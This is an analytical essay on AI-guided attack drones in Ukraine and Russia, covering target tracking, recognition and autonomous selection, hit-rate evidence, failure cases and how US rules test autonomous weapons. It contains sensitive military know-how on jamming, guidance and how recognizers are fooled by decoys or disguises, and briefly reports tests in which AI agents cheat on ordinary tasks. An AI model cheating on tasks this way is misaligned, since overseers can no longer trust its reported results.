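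Most of the attack drones in this war are small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Their weak point is the radio link. Russian units protect valuable vehicles and positions with jammers that drown out the pilot's signal within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from a Washington research institute. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, reports that jamming stops at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target.

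Reports about "AI drones" often don't distinguish between following an object that the pilot has marked, recognizing a kind of object, and choosing a target without human involvement. Many drones can follow a marked truck but cannot recognize it as a truck.

### Following what the pilot has marked

*Ukranian Drones* (Chivers, 2025), a repost of a New York Times Magazine article, describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other manufacturers' drones. The pilot flew until the camera showed a moving car, put a square cursor over it, selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the car by itself, and he took over again just before impact. The test continued this way for half an hour, and the driver tried various manoeuvres but never evaded the drone.

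Such trackers commonly work by comparing images. When the pilot locks on, the computer stores the patch of the image under the cursor. In the next frame, it searches near the old position for the patch that matches best. The distance between that match and the centre of the image shows how far the drone is off course, as an off-centre peck did in Skinner's bomb. A second program turns this distance into motor commands, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

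The target is hard to track because its image keeps changing as the drone approaches. A truck six metres long fills less than 1 degree of the view from 400 metres away and about 8.5 degrees from 40 metres. The truck would soon stop matching the computer's first patch, but updating the patch with every frame can let in a little of the background each time, until the drone is following a wall behind the truck. A guidance module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, uses a neural network to keep redrawing the target's outline, which should help keep the background out.

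A tracker does not need training on trucks, because an engineer can write its matching rule by hand. A drone that uses only such a rule has not learned its targeting, even if its maker advertises it as AI.

The Molniya, Russia's most widely documented system, also works this way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes this cheap winged drone of foam and plywood in detail. After the operator locks on, the onboard computer follows a moving object that contrasts with its surroundings, even if the signal fails. It does not classify the object as a tank or anything else. All the mass-produced versions have this feature, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone.

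Some evidence for this function comes from video that the Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the drone staying locked on its target after losing the pilot's signal.

### Recognizing a kind of object

Recognition requires a network trained on labelled pictures. For each frame of video, the network draws boxes around parts of the image and scores each box for every class it was trained on, such as "truck" or "tank". The software then shows the pilot the boxes whose scores exceed a threshold. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other classes. CSIS reports that ZIR detects them from a kilometre away.

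The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles. Pilots told Chivers that it often finds them before a person does. The Sea Hunt pigeons did the same job for a helicopter crew, and in both cases people decide how to respond. The drone attacks only what the pilot has designated.

The HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, can identify possible targets itself, but a pilot has to confirm a target before the drone attacks. A Ukrainian pilot told DW that the drone cannot distinguish destroyed targets from intact ones (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). A burnt-out truck still looks much like a working one, and if both were labelled only "truck" in the training data, the network was not trained to tell them apart.

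The evidence on Russia's Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, is less direct. SOFX reports that its targeting display has begun to show vehicle names instead of a general "target lock" message. This suggests that the software classifies targets, but doesn't show how often it does so correctly. A Lancet operator has said that he can switch on an aid called "Ira", which takes over in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one Lancet strike told CSIS that its flight path looked more like human steering than automated guidance.

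The Avengers team at Ukraine's defence ministry tests whether recognizers generalize by using validation images that do not overlap with the training data. For a particular Russian tank, these images show it in other paint colours, in camouflage, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net. According to CSIS, the set also helps developers assess false alarms. It should therefore include the same bushes and nets without a tank, because a network could otherwise pass the test by learning to recognize nets.

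### Choosing a target without a person

Before a drone can select its own target, people set a search area and the classes of object it may attack. The drone flies to the area, and its recognition software scores objects in the camera image. A rule then selects one, perhaps the one with the highest score, and the drone follows it as it would a target marked by a pilot. This requires little software beyond recognition, because the rule only has to replace the pilot's confirmation. A video of the attack might not show whether a pilot or the software chose the target.

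Wreckage can provide better evidence. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U, a Russian attack drone with an American Jetson Orin AI computer on a Chinese board. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS adds that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection network, and that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other communication link.

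CSIS is probably right that Russia has fielded a weapon that selects its own targets. The drones had no modem, so nobody could have confirmed a target in flight. That alone does not prove that the software chose the targets, because someone could have entered fixed coordinates before launch. But a drone that attacks fixed coordinates has little need for a network that detects vehicles.

CSIS's most striking example of autonomous target selection is weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. However, a remote operator could have redirected the drones. V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, and Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a pilot can also fly the V2U.

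Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation. Experts believed the three deaths, in July 2026, were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. According to Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control*, operators still appear to program the mission, route and general target area, while the software identifies objects there and picks the point of impact.

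Drones with autonomous guidance also struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, says some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones that struck Kyiv may not have done this, since "autonomous guidance" can also mean navigating without satellites.

Ukraine says it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. However, drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy has claimed that ten Ukrainian drones switched to "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, cut their communications, and found and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed his claim. The article also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's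 promotion of automatic terminal guidance.

The founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone made a more modest claim, telling Chivers that its software can navigate a drone to a distant place such as a seaport, then identify and attack a warship, a fuel tank or a parked aircraft. People choose the place and the kind of object, and the software finds the object. Letting the software choose which object to attack would be much more dangerous on a road with army trucks and buses than at a fuel depot, where every tank may be an acceptable target.

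The table shows what the evidence supports for three Ukrainian and three Russian systems. TFL-1 is The Fourth Law's module. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists a mode tuned for armoured targets among the module's functions.

| System | Follows a marked object | Recognizes kinds of object | Chooses a target without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
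| Underdog (Ukraine) | Yes, in a test a reporter watched | Not shown | No |
| TFL-1 (Ukraine) | Yes, in a demonstration | Partly, in its mode for armour | Not shown |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Yes, in combat | Yes, according to pilots | No, according to pilots |
| Molniya (Russia) | Yes | No | No |
| Lancet (Russia) | Yes, according to an operator | Probably, from its display | Not shown |
| V2U (Russia) | Not separately documented | Yes, from recovered software | Probably, from wreckage |

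### Hit rates with and without guidance

The published figures come from interviews, manufacturers and leaked documents. None comes from a trial that flew the same drones with the guidance on and off. RBC-Ukraine summarizes a *Le Monde* report on TFL-1, and Militarnyi summarizes *WELT*'s reporting on the HX-2.

| Drone | Hit rate | Number of trials | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most FPV drones, flown by hand | 10–15% | Not given | Operators, to CSIS |
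| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Not given | Operators, to CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous final approach | 70–80% | Not given | Soldiers and companies, to CSIS |
| TFL-1, first launches | 100% | 10 | Test data, in RBC-Ukraine |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% | Not given | Manufacturer, in Chivers |
| HF-1, Helsing's earlier drone | Over 50% | Not given | A sergeant who used it, to DW |
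| HX-2 in Ukraine | 36% | 14 | Ukrainian document, in Militarnyi |
| HX-2 in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Close to 100% | Not given | Manufacturer, in Militarnyi |

The guidance very probably helps, but it is hard to say how much. CSIS concludes that it makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, yet the success rates it gives, 10 to 20 percent without guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it, imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The rate without guidance is also uncertain. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. A rate of 75 percent would be only about twice that.

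The same official predicted that AI-operated drones would reach about 80 percent. CSIS's interviewees gave almost the same figure the next year, but they may have been repeating a number already well known in the industry rather than one they had measured.

A hit rate also depends on which flights the unit counts. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, lose 40 to jamming and crashes before they can lock on, and hit the target with 45 of the other 60. The guidance succeeds in 75 percent of attempts, but only 45 percent of launches end in a hit. The Bumblebee's manufacturer advertises a "direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance", which sounds like the first kind of rate. Pilots also decide when to lock on, and they may do so mainly when the target is easy to see, which would raise the guidance's success rate.

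The sources also do not share a definition of a hit. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, usually gets a drone to a tank but cannot guarantee that it strikes a weak point. In April 2025 a Bumblebee hit a heavily protected Russian vehicle, which kept moving until a second Bumblebee stopped it. That is two successes in two attempts if every strike on the vehicle counts, but only one if the strike has to stop it.

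The small samples also leave the hit rates uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, TFL-1's ten hits in ten launches show only that its true rate is at least 74 percent, the same as for a mine dog with ten finds out of ten. The HX-2's five hits in 14 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. This result is poor enough to show that Helsing's results elsewhere did not carry over to those flights in Ukraine, but not that the learned guidance was at fault. Welt blamed unstable video, limited target acquisition and rigid touch controls. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some HX-2s in field trials lacked the AI guidance components.

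Kyiv Post reports that only 25 percent of the HX-2 drones could launch in one regiment's frontline tests. If a quarter of a batch launched and 36 percent of those hit, only 9 percent of the batch would hit a target, and better software would not help the drones that failed to launch. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different documents.

A fair comparison would use only a tiny share of Ukraine's FPV drones, since the country made more than 1.5 million in 2024, or over 4,000 a day. A unit could take 100 identical drones, switch the guidance on in 50 chosen at random, and count every launch. If the true success rates were 75 and 40 percent, the test would almost certainly show a difference.

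### Lost locks, decoys and civilian cars

The Lancet's target lock is the best-known example of a feature that seems to have been withdrawn. In late 2023, videos of its operators' screens showed a box following the target and the words "target locked". In one incident, according to SOFX, the lock slid from a vehicle to a pile of debris. Trackers make this sort of error when part of the background gets into their stored image of the target.

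By February 2024, the box and the message had disappeared from recent videos. The journalist David Hambling concluded that Russia had released the software too early and recalled it. In Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, three experts said he was probably right, though nobody outside Russia could confirm it. The later display of vehicle names suggests the developers kept working on the software.

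The commander of Ukraine's Typhoon drone unit described a similar problem to Forbes. He said his men had tested a guidance system "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, and that it could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background. The US Navy reported much the same about its pigeons. Underdog's successful test avoided this difficulty because the car was alone in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. According to WhoWhatWhy, The Fourth Law has used a somewhat harder target, an old Lada covered with metal netting, on a test road near Kyiv.

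Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. If the pilot marks a decoy, a tracker will follow it just as it would a real tank, and a recognizer may label it a tank because it looks like one. Ukrainian engineers often retrain their networks on new images in response. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also limit what a camera can record, and a smokescreen should do the same. The first Bumblebees had no night cameras. When DW's reporter watched an HX-2 mission, the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew called it off.

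The hardest recognition problem may be telling which civilian vehicles are carrying soldiers. Calibre Defence points out that armoured vehicles and howitzers look unlike anything else a drone is likely to see, but both armies carry many of their soldiers in ordinary cars and vans. To identify one of these as military, the drone would have to see uniformed soldiers getting in. Training on more pictures of vans cannot solve this, since an army van and a family's van may be the same model.

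Even a recognizer that usually told military vehicles from civilian ones could do great harm. Suppose it labels 90 percent of military vehicles and 5 percent of civilian vehicles as military, and passes over a road with 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles. It will label 9 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones as military. A Bumblebee pilot could look at all 19 and reject the mistakes, but nobody could do that for a V2U without a modem.

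Sending several drones would do little to prevent targeting mistakes if they all carried the same network. CSIS describes V2Us that fly in groups of six or seven and may recognize one another by markings on their wings. If one mistook a bus for an army truck, the others probably would too, as with pigeons trained on the same photographs.

### How units came to trust or reject them

Ukrainian units judged the systems mainly by trying them. One frontline unit was sceptical of TFL-1 but ordered a first batch after a demonstration. Serhii, a technical consultant for the Khartia Brigade, which flies Bumblebees, had tested 15 semiautonomous attack drones from different manufacturers and thought the Bumblebee was the best. He told Chivers that at first it needed a professional pilot, but "now it can fly with a newbie".

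The improvement came from quick software updates based on combat use. Engineers were on call during the first combat flights in late 2024. Pilots told them what did not work, the developers analysed the flight data, and the drone teams downloaded new software. The early Bumblebees attacked stationary targets, such as the entrance to a cellar where soldiers were sheltering. In January 2025 one stopped a moving truck, and in April two stopped the armoured vehicle. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes how another of Schmidt's drones, the winged Hornet, was attacking Russian supply lines by 2026.

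The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* reports that some in the Ukrainian military have pushed back against the futuristic talk of Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, who has made AI weapons central to his strategy. An officer who introduces new technology in the Khartia brigade told the newspaper that these weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. His brigade used them anyway because they could get through jamming that stopped human-controlled ones.

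Bloomberg and Helsing interpreted the HX-2's early results differently. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the drone's setbacks had reduced Ukrainian demand and that Germany planned no further order until Ukraine showed interest. Helsing rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions and said that one unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after testing it. In July 2026, the company told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

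Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit that DW visited, still wanted to work with the HX-2. He had seen the earlier HF-1 perform badly and then improve after the manufacturer responded to complaints. But others criticized the HF-1 as expensive and ineffective, and in November 2025 about 40 percent of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's inventory. A unit may get a much better weapon than the overall figures suggest if the manufacturer responds to its complaints.

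Skinner tested his pigeons in a simulator because he was not allowed to try them in a real bomb. Ukrainian developers get feedback from the field and can learn within days how a drone behaved in real smoke and jamming. A second drone often films the strike, so they can also see many of the misses.

Combat use has two weaknesses as a test of this software. The software changes so often that a hit rate collected over several months may describe a mixture of versions, including some no longer in use. Pilots also report only what happened to the targets they attacked, which reveals little about whether the software would mistake an ambulance or a farmer's tractor for a target. Measuring that false-alarm rate requires showing a fixed version of the software many objects it should leave alone and counting its mistakes. The lack of such a measurement is tolerable when the software only draws boxes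 for a pilot, but the false-alarm rate may be the most important number for a drone that picks its own target, and no one has published it for the V2U.

Formal demonstrations have revealed faults that satisfied users might tolerate. Janes learned at a US Army range that the second version of the Bumblebee, which soldiers were testing against other drones, still did not always recognize targets accurately.

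Low prices also made acceptance easier. TFL-1 costs around $50 to $100. A unit needs about seven drones for each hit at a hit rate of 15 percent, but only two at 50 percent, so the module could pay for itself at a hit rate well below the advertised 80 percent. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that Ukrainians were in no position to specify perfection. That reasoning applies when a miss only means using another cheap drone, not when the drone attacks the wrong vehicle.

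### Skinner's argument about jamming

Today's guidance modules track the target with a camera, and a jammer that drowns out radio signals can't block the light coming from the target. Skinner's group claimed the same advantage for its pigeons in 1943.

A drone, however, usually gets this protection only after the pilot has locked on. Skinner's bomb would have had its target in view when the aircraft released it and would have needed no radio link, whereas an FPV pilot needs the link to find and mark the target. TFL-1 works over the last 400 to 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone enters a 300-metre jamming zone. At 110 kilometres an hour, the drone flies itself for about 13 to 16 seconds. Underdog extended its range from 400 to 2,000 metres, which a drone would cover in just over a minute at the same speed.

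Larger jammers can cut the link much earlier. VGI-9's cruise mode partly solves this by holding the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, where the pilot can start searching again. The V2U without a modem, like the pigeon, has no link to jam, but nobody can call off its attack.

Onboard guidance also shortens the delay that worried the scientists who heard Skinner's case in 1944. CSIS mentions lags of two to three seconds between an FPV drone and its pilot. In the simple steering model used earlier for the Pelican, a drone steered with a two-second delay stays stable only if it turns less than about 0.8 degrees per second for each degree of error. An onboard tracker that responded in a tenth of a second would let the drone correct 20 times as strongly without starting to swing. A good pilot does better than this model predicts by anticipating the target's movement,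 but a fast onboard tracker still has a large advantage against a vehicle that turns at the last moment.

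## How the United States tests and approves learned targeting

American officials have disclosed only a few test results for learned recognizers, mostly in speeches and interviews. The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, publishes its rules for approving autonomous weapons. The rules require realistic testing but let officials decide what counts as realistic. The disclosed results help show whether testing under such rules would reveal a bad recognizer.

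### Wrong three times in four, and 90 percent confident

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognizing missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in sensor data recorded at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. On the new data it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

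The 90 percent in the title was the confidence level the program assigned to its answers, most of which were wrong.

A confidence figure is only another output of the network. Many classifiers calculate a raw score for each possible answer, raise e to the power of each score, and divide each result by their total so that the confidences add up to 100 percent. If "missile" scores 2.2 points more than "no missile", the confidence in "missile" is e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + 1), or about 90 percent. Any picture with that gap gets the same confidence, even one unlike anything in the training data. The Air Force has not explained how its program calculated confidence, but a formula like this could produce the same fault.

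Testers can check a program's confidence by collecting the answers it gives with about 90 percent confidence and counting how many are right. Twenty pictures from the new sensor would have been enough here. If a program were right 90 percent of the time, it would get five or fewer of the 20 right less than once in a billion such tests.

Simpson blamed the training data. He was probably right, since radar recognizers also fail at unfamiliar angles. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once, and changing them one at a time would have shown which mattered. For example, if the program had learned to report one missile per picture, it would have found only a quarter of the missiles in a picture of four, even if it could recognize missiles perfectly well from above.

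More varied training images would help, but images of foreign missiles are scarce. Developers increasingly add artificial images generated from real ones. They need to test the network on real images, because the missiles in the artificial images may share a flaw that the network can learn to recognize instead of the missile itself.

### Maven beside human analysts

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 as its main effort to identify objects in drone video and other imagery with software. A week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In later tests, according to press reports, Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven reportedly did worse in snow.

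The tests may have used different imagery and counted different objects, so these figures do not show that Maven got worse after its first trials. They also do not measure false alarms. If they are detection rates, Maven's value depends heavily on how analysts use it. The table assumes that Maven and the analysts miss tanks independently.

| How the search works | Tanks found out of 100 |
|---|---|
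| Analysts examine every image | 84 |
| Maven examines every image | 60 |
| Analysts have time for only half of the images | 42 |
| Analysts check only what Maven flags | 50 |
| Analysts and Maven both examine every image, and either can report a tank | 94 |

A recognizer that is less accurate than analysts can still help them when they are short of time. If they had enough time, they would find 34 fewer tanks by looking only where Maven pointed. The last row is optimistic, because a tank under snow or a net is likely to be hard for both the analysts and Maven to recognize.

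### Marines under a cardboard box

In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing to detect people. According to Business Insider, DARPA's engineers spent six days training the system with a team of Marines. They then placed it in the middle of a roundabout, and eight Marines tried to approach it undetected.

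All eight Marines succeeded. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, quoting the book, says that two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds that Marines pretended to be trees.

The story comes from one man's recollection, quoted by Scharre, not from a test report. It is believable because the engineers had apparently trained the system to detect people walking, and a somersaulting Marine does not look like someone walking. But it does not provide a missed-target rate for ordinary use, since the accounts give no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally.

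The exercise was still a good kind of test, because people with a reason to win chose the conditions. Within a day they found several conditions the engineers had not covered. Adding pictures of cardboard boxes to the training data would fix one of these failures but would not show how many others remained.

### Few current figures

Maven is now much more important. In 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record and pushed for every service to adopt it by September, Air Force Times reports. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run Maven's imagery work since 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no figure there. The older 60 percent figure may be well out of date, but there seems to be no newer public one.

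The war with Iran provides little evidence about accuracy. US forces used Maven and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. One strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links that strike to failures in the databases that list targets, though critics blamed such errors on excessive reliance on AI. If the databases were at fault, a better recognizer might not have prevented the strike, because software can correctly identify a building whose database entry doesn't show that it has become a school.

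Operators also have doubts. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that at least one pilot turned off the AI assistant during DARPA tests in fighter cockpits. Major General Luke Cropsey, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, wanted narrow uses in which people have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. People can check a list of suggested targets this way, but they don't have time to check the choice of a weapon that recognizes its target seconds before impact.

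### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to attack only targets that an operator has chosen.

Every system in either category must go through realistic tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The system must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. After the first operational tests, developers must test any further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

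Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that the test plans are adequate. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the legal review. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate testing requirements.

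The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it is enough for a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, without a person approving each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats defended the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances.

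### Semi-autonomous by intention

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The table shows how the directive would probably treat several systems if an American service proposed them today.

| System | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon-guided bomb dropped at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Anti-tank dog released at a chosen tank | Semi-autonomous | No |
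| Drone that follows a truck the pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Crewed ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | No, because of an exemption for defence |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
| Maven, when it only suggests targets | Probably not a weapon system | The directive probably does not apply |

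The anti-tank dog shows a weakness in these categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to attack only what the operator selected. A handler would intend the dog to attack the German tank in front of it, but nothing in the dog's known training taught it to tell that tank from a Soviet one nearby. That intention would make the dog semi-autonomous, even though in practice the dog might choose the target.

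Software can have the same problem. Suppose an operator sends a drone toward a particular column of enemy tanks, and the drone finds them with its own recognizer when it arrives. Under the directive, such a weapon can count as semi-autonomous if operating procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view. The procedures therefore have to compensate for whatever the recognizer cannot distinguish, much as the Soviet army did in 1943 when it forbade using dogs alongside its own tanks.

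Just Security describes a case in which a tank column scatters during the 20 minutes after an aircraft spots it. The operator selected that column, but the drone would have to search for individual tanks that might not have belonged to it. The directive says that a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group. It does not say how far a group can spread out before it no longer counts as one.

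### Testing a learner whose rule is unknown

The directive does not forbid a weapon whose developers do not know which cue its recognizer uses. It calls for technologies that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but only as "appropriate" to the possible consequences of a mistake. An engineer might meet this requirement by documenting the training images and the network's design, but those records would not show whether the network had learned to recognize tanks or the ground beneath them.

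The testing requirement is more useful, because it applies to what the weapon does and not to how well anyone understands it. A good test team could use it to demand trials in unfamiliar places, tests that expose shortcuts, and a few Marines with cardboard boxes. A less careful team could test the weapon on one range in good weather and call the conditions realistic. The directive leaves at least four decisions to the officials in charge:

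- **Places and backgrounds.** Tests must be realistic, but no rule says that they must include settings absent from the training data.
- **Countermeasures.** Testers have to decide which disguises count as "practicable". A cardboard box certainly would, but they would have to think of it.
- **Acceptable error rates.** The directive gives no maximum rate for missed targets or false alarms, and no number of trials. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability.
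- **Changes that require a new review.** An approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ". Officials decide what is substantial.

The missile recognizer would have been difficult to judge under the last of these, because a new sensor and a steeper angle are not on the list, and an official could reasonably have said that the mission and targets were the same. The directive also requires reviewers to check that someone will monitor changes in the data a weapon receives. Under that rule, the new sensor should have triggered more testing, provided someone recognized the change as important.

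There are good reasons to leave exact test conditions out of a general directive. A gun that defends a ship from missiles and a drone that hunts trucks have to tolerate different errors, and a fixed list of disguises would soon be out of date. But the people who choose the conditions may be under pressure to deliver the weapon. The contractors who built the CIA's recognizers in the 1960s saw the same danger when each company picked its own test photographs.

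Officials would have to be more specific if they set a numerical standard. By the rule of three, testers would need to show a recognizer about 3,000 different civilian vehicles, in varied settings and without error, to be 95 percent confident that it mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 for a target. Few programmes could stage this with real vehicles, so most would need recorded images and a smaller number of live trials.

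The directive leaves the detailed methods to other documents, including the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon with new data. Quick reprogramming makes it easier to correct a shortcut the weapon has learned, but someone has to find the shortcut first.

### New rules and a smaller test office

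On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rules.

The memorandum distinguishes reliability, which means performing as required "under given conditions", from robustness, which includes performance outside the intended conditions. The missile recognizer may have been reliable with its first sensor, but it was not robust. The memorandum also orders intelligence and defence officials to write standard methods for testing AI, though the government may not publish all of them.

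The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the policy's existing review into law and require systems to record the "data and logic" of their target selection. A learned recognizer's logic is hard to record, and even its builders may not know it. Recording the image and the scores would still help investigators see what the software had mistaken for a target.

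The bill would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units reported honestly, the register could reveal the false alarms that operators catch before an attack, which combat hit rates do not include.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the services that buy the weapons, would be responsible for checking that they work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, saying the office performed redundant and nonessential functions that got in the way of fielding weapons quickly. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

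Some of the office's work may well have overlapped with the services' own tests, but a second test by an independent office is valuable because it can repeat the first under different conditions. With fewer staff, the office will probably have to rely more on tests designed by the services that want the weapon, while Congress considers giving it more work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

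A supplier can also refuse to let the military use its software in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had worked with the Pentagon since 2024 and won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

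Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he thought such weapons might eventually prove critical for defence. In emails to the Pentagon, he based the company's position on its training and testing of Claude and its knowledge of how the model fails.

Amodei's claim is plausible. Gray Swan found in tests that even the better software agents, including Anthropic's, sometimes cheat on ordinary computer tasks. But those tests did not involve weapons, and Anthropic does not seem to have published Claude's error rates in choosing targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so there is no combat record to consult either.

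The government mainly argued about authority. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). After Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude, officials reportedly feared that the company might object to some operations. The government later told a court that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

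The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that when Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He did not dispute the point about reliability, but objected that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Amodei replied publicly that the department makes military decisions, not private companies. He had also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

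Both sides had a reasonable concern. A supplier's ban would still apply even if the Pentagon's tests showed that a weapon was reliable, which gives the supplier a say in a decision the military normally makes. But without the ban, the main safeguard against an unreliable weapon would be a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the Pentagon can also waive the senior review that the directive requires. A promise to use Claude lawfully would not ensure that anyone had tested it well.

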